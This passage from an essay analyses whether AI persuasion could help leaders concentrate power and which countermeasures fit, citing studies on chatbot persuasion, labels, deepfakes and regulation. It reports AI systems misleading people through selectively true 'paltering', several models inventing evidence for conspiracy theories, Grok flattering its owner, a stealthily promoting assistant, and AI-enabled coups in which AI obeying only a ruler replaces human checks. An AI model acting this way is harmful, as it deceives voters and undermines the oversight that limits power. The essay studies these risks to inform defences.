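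One objection is that parties can no longer act as gatekeepers. Bennett and Livingston's *Platforms, politics, and the crisis of democracy* argues that online networks now work as political organisations and can overwhelm a party's gatekeepers, as Trump's movement did in the Republican Party. If so, telling party leaders to be braver won't help much. Daly and Jones's *Parties versus Democracy* adds that once an outsider or an extreme wing has captured an established party, the party can itself dismantle democracy. The party's control over nominations then protects the leader from rivals.

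Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that gatekeeping also has a downside for democracy. The party bosses who kept out demagogues could keep out popular reformers just as easily, and for much of that period they worked in a system that denied most Black southerners the vote.

### Do elites give in to the leader or to his voters?

Simon doubts that AI persuasion will decide elections soon, and in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* he calls AI's persuasive power "the least of anyone's problems" compared with the danger from elites. He writes that elected leaders with authoritarian instincts can seemingly violate the rule of law with impunity, while business and media elites accept or even support it.

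But elites often give in because the leader is popular. Frantz told the Kettering Foundation that a Republican who wants the party's nomination now has to stay in Trump's favour. His favour matters because primary voters listen to him. Other Republicans could see the risk of opposing him from what happened to the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach him after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Four retired before the next election, four lost their primaries and only two kept their seats.

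Boris Johnson's fall in Britain is ambiguous evidence for Simon's argument. Conservative members of Parliament forced him out in 2022, less than three years after he had won them a large majority, and Frantz cites this as an example of a party restraining its leader. But he had become very unpopular by then, so his colleagues had less to fear from his supporters. The party's strength, his unpopularity, or both could explain his removal.

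The reply is weaker for business and media elites. The owner of a newspaper or technology company does not have to win a primary, and may give in to protect a government contract or avoid an investigation. A president can apply this pressure even when most of the public dislikes him. So public support probably explains much of why elected politicians acquiesce, but less of why people with money at stake do.

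If so, the support that matters most comes from the people who can end a politician's career. A leader could be unpopular nationally and still control his party through the minority who vote in its primaries. Using AI to keep those voters loyal might bring him more power than using it to win over opponents. The experiments described earlier mostly tested whether AI wins over people who disagree, so they provide little evidence about whether it can keep supporters loyal.

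### Taking power without winning people over

Persuasion is only a small part of Hadshar's account of how AI could concentrate power. She describes three routes:

- Power grabs, in which people use AI to seize control of governments or other institutions.
- Economic forces, which could make a company or country so rich that it can ignore existing institutions. Governments might also lose a reason to serve their citizens if most tax revenue came from AI companies instead of people's work.
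- Epistemic interference, which makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and to act together. Persuasion campaigns belong here, along with secrecy, biased AI advisers and change that is too fast to follow.

Hadshar thinks epistemic interference alone probably won't lead to extreme concentration of power, but could make the other two routes easier. She also thinks AI could help someone persuade officials rather than the public. It could help them lobby each member of Congress individually, for example by combining tailored arguments with offers of money and help with re-election. In an interview with Qureshi, she says narrower groups, such as journalists and supreme courts, may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole.

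*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a ruler might stop needing other people's support. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. They all have some power because they can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs and obeyed only the ruler, that power would disappear. Strikes would achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him.

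A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 1,000 people, any one of them could stop it by exposing it, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes the plan is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to take part, the chance is:

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Real people influence one another, and exposing a plot does not always stop it. But no plausible gain in popularity would change a ruler's chances this much. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order at any time, but voters can remove a leader only every few years, and only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. A leader who no longer needed officials and soldiers could ignore an election he had lost.

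This danger depends on much stronger conditions than AI persuasion does. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI systems will surpass top human experts in areas such as military strategy and public administration, and that governments and armies will put them in charge of important work. They expect armies to be cautious about this, though competition with other countries could rush them. A coup might not require replacing a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded when the rest of the army did not intervene. But no country has yet come close to automating its army and civil service, so leaders still need many people to cooperate.

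An official or company executive without charisma could also do this if he controlled the right systems. Popularity could still help at the start, because a trusted leader would probably find it easier to get such systems approved, for example as a way to save money or defend the country. Once the systems were in place, he could stay in power even if he became unpopular.

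## Which countermeasures fit the risk?

The best-supported way to weaken AI persuasion is to tell people what a chatbot is trying to make them believe. In a 2026 experiment, this halved the chatbot's effect, while telling people that it was an AI did nothing. But the assistants people already use could reach far more voters than a campaign's bot, so rules that stop owners from making their assistants favour a candidate may matter more. Those rules are also the countermeasure that a ruling leader could most easily abuse.

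| Measure | Link it could weaken | Main cost to legitimate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring accuracy | AI persuades | Somebody has to decide what is accurate |
| Labels and disclosure | AI persuades | Voters also distrust honest advertisements |
| Company bans on campaigning | AI reaches voters | Small campaigns lose a cheap tool |
| Bans on imitating candidates | AI builds support for a person | Satirists, and leaders who can't appear in person, lose a way to speak |
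| Neutrality and equal-access rules | Rivals cannot cancel it | Companies lose some control over their products' answers |

None of these measures affects the last step, turning support into power, which depends more on limits on office and on parties being willing to refuse a leader.

### Making chatbots tell the truth

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after a chatbot argued for or against it. Fact-checking software judged 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

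| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, but a short instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the chatbot's ability to spread these theories by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot with this instruction didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it because the facts contradicted it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect.

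The chatbot could still persuade people with true but misleading statements. It picked out suggestive facts and omitted the context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". Among conversations with the ordinary and unsafeguarded versions, the most accurate quarter still raised belief by about 11 points.

Selective truths would probably help a leader more than they help a conspiracy theorist. Accurate evidence for a false theory soon runs out, but most leaders have some real achievements. A chatbot working for Nayib Bukele could truthfully describe the fall in gang violence in El Salvador without mentioning the judges his party dismissed. An accuracy rule would stop it from inventing crime figures but might not change much else. The rule would also be hard to apply to claims that a leader is brave or honest.

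A stricter rule could require a chatbot to give the other side's best points too. Parties have never had to do this in their leaflets, and making them do so would seriously restrict political speech. The rule would be easier to justify for a general assistant whose owner presents it as neutral.

Companies can also build models that refuse to mislead people. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. So a capable model can have this safeguard, but a campaign that wanted to lie could use one of the other three.

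Corrections worked well in these experiments. After participants talked with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, a second chatbot told them that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, ending about six points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, and participants had already agreed to take part. A leader's followers might never see a correction, or might not trust whoever made it.

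Corrections may also be less able to repair feelings about a person. In an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands watched genuine or fake videos of politicians. Fact-checks made the fakes less believable but did not restore the politicians' reputations, according to Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The damage still largely faded within a week.

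### Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot makers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that idea in the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The chatbot used the most persuasive prompt from the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

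| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 points |
| The same label, with the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found similar results for written policy messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, even though many readers of the unlabelled messages did not realise that an AI had written them. People who are convinced by an argument's facts may not care who wrote it.

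People who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Seeing the instructions reduced persuasion by more than the 28% that DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people that ChatGPT favoured the other party, although the two studies used different issues and models.

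A real campaign would probably lose less from such a notice. One of the instructions that participants read was to hide the chatbot's purpose. That looks bad, and a campaign that had to publish its instructions would drop it. People might also stop reading these notices after seeing many of them. The notice would add little to a leader's official chatbot, since everyone would expect that chatbot to support the leader. It would be most useful when a bot looks neutral or hides its sponsor.

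Disclosing a chatbot's purpose seems a reasonable burden for campaigns, because they can still make any argument they like and nobody has to rule on whether it is true. A false statement about the chatbot's purpose would defeat the rule, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Labels on images and videos

Labels work somewhat better on pictures, because a picture seems to be evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans each saw a post with a misleading AI image. In one experiment, a label saying that AI had made the image reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations. In the other, a label that also warned the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34. The plain AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would like or share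 the post.

Even a direct warning leaves part of the effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of an invented official admitting that he took a bribe, then asked whether he was guilty on a scale from −3 to 3. The average answer was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a warning that the video was a deepfake. Among people who watched a version in which noise hid the confession, it was −0.29. The share of the effect that the warning removed was therefore:

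(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 63%

Each group had fewer than 50 people, so this figure is rough. The story was also fictional, and some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a puzzle.

Incorrect warnings also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky flagged a real video as a deepfake, the average answer was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without the warning. A leader filmed taking a bribe might benefit similarly by calling the footage AI-generated, at least among people who trust him.

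Labels can also make people distrust the candidate who uses them. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a New York University study in which about a thousand people watched advertisements for fictional candidates. They found a candidate less trustworthy and less appealing when the advertisement carried an AI disclaimer. In attack advertisements, the disclaimer tended to hurt the sponsor more than the target. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that a study by a foundation of American political consultants found that disclaimers caused mistrust even when an advertisement contained no AI. Consultants have an interest in that finding, but it fits the New York University study.

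So a campaign has good reason to leave the label off if it can. In early September 2026, 69% of known AI campaign ads had no disclaimer, and these made up 78% of the spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The true share of ads without disclaimers is probably higher, because the project found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

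### American state laws

There is no federal rule on labels, so many states have written their own. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with laws on AI election content in July 2026. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) counted 29 in August, perhaps because it left out California and Hawaii, where courts have blocked such laws. The number is still growing. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont enacted laws in the first half of 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

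Most of these states require a disclaimer, often only in the 90 days before an election. Minnesota and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates for a set period before the vote, and Maryland bans them all year. Enforcement has barely begun. OPB (2026) reports that the first test case for Oregon's 2024 disclosure law concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of AI videos before losing a Republican congressional primary in May 2026.

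The Senate race in Texas shows how little a short ban covers. The state's ban applies only in the last 30 days before an election, but the national Republican committee for Senate races published an advertisement in March, eight months before the vote. The advertisement showed an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico reading out posts that, according to PolitiFact, he had written. A rule against false statements might not cover it either, since the words were his own.

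Courts object to these laws mainly because they can punish satire. A federal judge blocked much of one California law in 2024 for that reason. Satire can be hard to separate from deception. Rogelberg describes an advertisement by Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. Viewers would probably take the crayon as a joke, but some might believe he gave the speech.

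Laws on political deepfakes mostly protect politicians from their opponents. Minnesota's ban, for example, covers only deepfakes that the candidate has not authorised, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A leader can still clone his own voice or use AI to portray himself as a superhero. Some disclaimer laws might require him to label this content, but Imran Khan's staff labelled his cloned voice anyway, and Prabowo Subianto's cartoon image was recognisable as a cartoon without a label. The laws therefore do little about a leader's own use of AI, which seems more likely than AI attacks to build a personal following.

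### European rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies them as political, names the sponsor and the election, and shows whether the sponsor targeted them. Online, sponsors may use personal data to target advertisements only if people supplied the data themselves and separately agreed to its use for political advertising. Sponsors may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

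Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that this regulation does not govern AI chatbots. That seems right for a general assistant that answers a voter's question. It is less clear for a party's own chatbot, because the regulation defines political advertising as spreading certain messages "by any means", including through in-house activities. If courts decide that such a chatbot counts as political advertising, the party would have to disclose who is behind it, but not the instructions the chatbot was given.

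Limits on personal data would do little to make chatbots less persuasive, since tailoring messages with that data adds so little to their effect. The limits are still worth having because they protect privacy.

The regulation also led Google and Meta to stop selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025. Both companies said the rules were unworkable. An unknown candidate can no longer buy advertisements on their platforms, while a leader with millions of followers can still post to them for free. This could make existing fame more valuable, although the advertisements had also helped rich parties.

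The AI Act adds two rules relevant to persuasion. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these clearly impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm, so a chatbot that openly gives voters accurate arguments would be legal. The act also treats AI systems intended to influence people's votes as high-risk, so their makers will have to assess the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

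The act places further duties on the makers of the most powerful models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can meet these duties, and it lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that every signatory must assess. This means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must test a model for this risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing it, and report to the EU's AI Office.

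OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter that contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules. But the companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. A model that passed every test before release could also still favour a leader if its owner later changed its instructions.

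### What AI companies allow

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework three months before the EU published its code. Under the 2023 version of this Preparedness Framework, the company rated each new model's persuasiveness from low to critical. In April 2025 it limited the framework to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either sudden or impossible to remedy. By "severe" OpenAI means, for example, the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

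The decision is defensible by those conditions, since the effects of a conversation mostly fade and people can correct false beliefs. But a leader who used persuasion to escape the limits on his power could do damage that lasted for decades. Dropping the category also ended the framework's regular measurement of how persuasive OpenAI's models are becoming, though university researchers have filled some of that gap.

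The other companies' rules on campaigning are looser than OpenAI's, which forbade political campaigning and lobbying in its usage policy of October 2025. Anthropic had a similar ban but narrowed it in September 2025 to deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Google's general policy of December 2024 does not forbid campaigning as such, though it forbids impersonating someone to deceive unless the user discloses the impersonation.

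A ban on AI imitations of candidates could make AI persuasion less likely to build support for individual politicians, but it could also restrict politicians who have few other ways to reach voters. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that spoke as Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Phillips's supporters had paid for the bot, and it disclosed that it was an AI. The suspension took a tool away from a little-known challenger. The same rule would have blocked AI imitations of Imran Khan, whom Pakistan's government had already banned from the airwaves.

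Company bans also work only if campaigns need the company. A persuasive model can run on a laptop, so a party with one competent engineer could do without a supplier. The bans therefore mainly affect campaigns that want to follow the rules.

### Testing whether a chatbot is neutral

Two companies published tests of their chatbots' political neutrality in autumn 2025. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as an essay for a Democratic policy and one for a Republican policy. Another model judged whether each pair got equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI used about 500 questions, some deliberately loaded, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias.

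Users have a different impression. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, and on average the participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both results can be true, because a model can help both sides equally well with an essay and still sound left-wing when someone asks for its view.

Measuring a chatbot's balance between parties doesn't show whether it favors an individual leader. Grok 4 scored 96% for balance in the same month that Grok was flattering Elon Musk. A more relevant test would ask the chatbot to praise and criticize each party's leader and the chatbot's owner, using the same wording for each person.

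Outside auditors could probably catch an assistant that secretly promoted someone. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the stealthy assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor held 100 similar conversations, the chance that the subject never came up would be:

0.966^100 ≈ 3%

A thousand conversations would make the chance negligible and cost very little. The calculation assumes that the assistant treats the auditor like everyone else. But an owner could target only users in a few marginal districts, so auditors would need accounts that resemble those of real voters. They would also have to know which remarks to look for.

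### Equal time for chatbots

American broadcasting law has dealt with a similar problem since 1927. A station that gives or sells time to one candidate must offer the same opportunity to others running for the same office, though news programmes have been exempt since 1959. The rule can also limit the advantage a candidate gets from fame. In 1976 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that it applied to Ronald Reagan's old films, so a station that showed one during his campaign might have owed his opponents airtime.

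Other democracies rely more on public broadcasters. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio and gives parties free broadcasts instead. German public broadcasters also give parties free slots, with more for larger parties. In 2014, Germany's constitutional court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster, to keep it independent.

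A chatbot has no airtime to divide, and its answer depends on what the voter asks. An equivalent rule might work like this:

1. Every candidate in an election can submit answers to the same set of questions, and assistants with many users must draw on these when voters ask about the race.
2. The owner may not instruct or train the assistant to favour a candidate, and publishes its instructions. xAI began to publish Grok's in May 2025, after the remarks about South Africa.
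3. Independent auditors regularly ask the same questions about every candidate and publish the differences.

Germany already has something like the first part. Before elections, its Federal Agency for Civic Education runs Wahl-O-Mat, a website where voters compare their opinions with the parties' own answers. People used it more than 20 million times before the 2021 election. Even a tool this simple can be unfair. In 2019 a court stopped it for a few days because users could compare themselves with only eight parties at once, which disadvantaged small parties.

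Such a rule would help unknown candidates most, because assistants often have little information about them. It would do less about a famous leader, whom voters ask about more often. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. The Supreme Court accepted fairness rules for broadcasters in 1969 because frequencies were scarce, but in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print candidates' replies to criticism. A chatbot seems closer to a newspaper because offering one doesn't require a scarce frequency, although a handful of companies have most of the users.

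### When the referee is also a candidate

Whoever enforces a neutrality rule must decide what counts as neutral, and a ruling leader may appoint that person. In January 2026 the FCC, whose chairman is an ally of Trump, warned broadcasters that talk shows might not qualify for the news exemption. The next month, the talk-show host Stephen Colbert said that CBS's lawyers had kept an interview with Talarico off the air. CBS replied that it had only warned the programme that other candidates might be entitled to equal time. A rule meant to protect a leader's rivals thus helped keep an opponent of his party off television. Millions watched the interview on YouTube instead.

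Vague rules on AI would be even easier to abuse. A regulator could treat accurate criticism of the leader as bias, or demand that assistants describe a disputed election the way the government does. The leader might not need to win in court, because a company that depends on government contracts could give in before a ruling. Private rules can be just as indiscriminate. The broadcasters' code that ended Father Coughlin's radio career could also have silenced a more deserving critic of the government.

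Narrow duties are therefore safer than broad ones. A regulator can check whether a campaign disclosed its sponsor and its chatbot's instructions without judging anyone's opinions. Assessing accuracy and neutrality takes more judgement, so it is better left to auditors who publish their methods, and courts that can overrule them, than to a ministry.

A regulator's formal independence may not last, however. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's government created a new media regulator, and his two-thirds majority in parliament chose all of its members.
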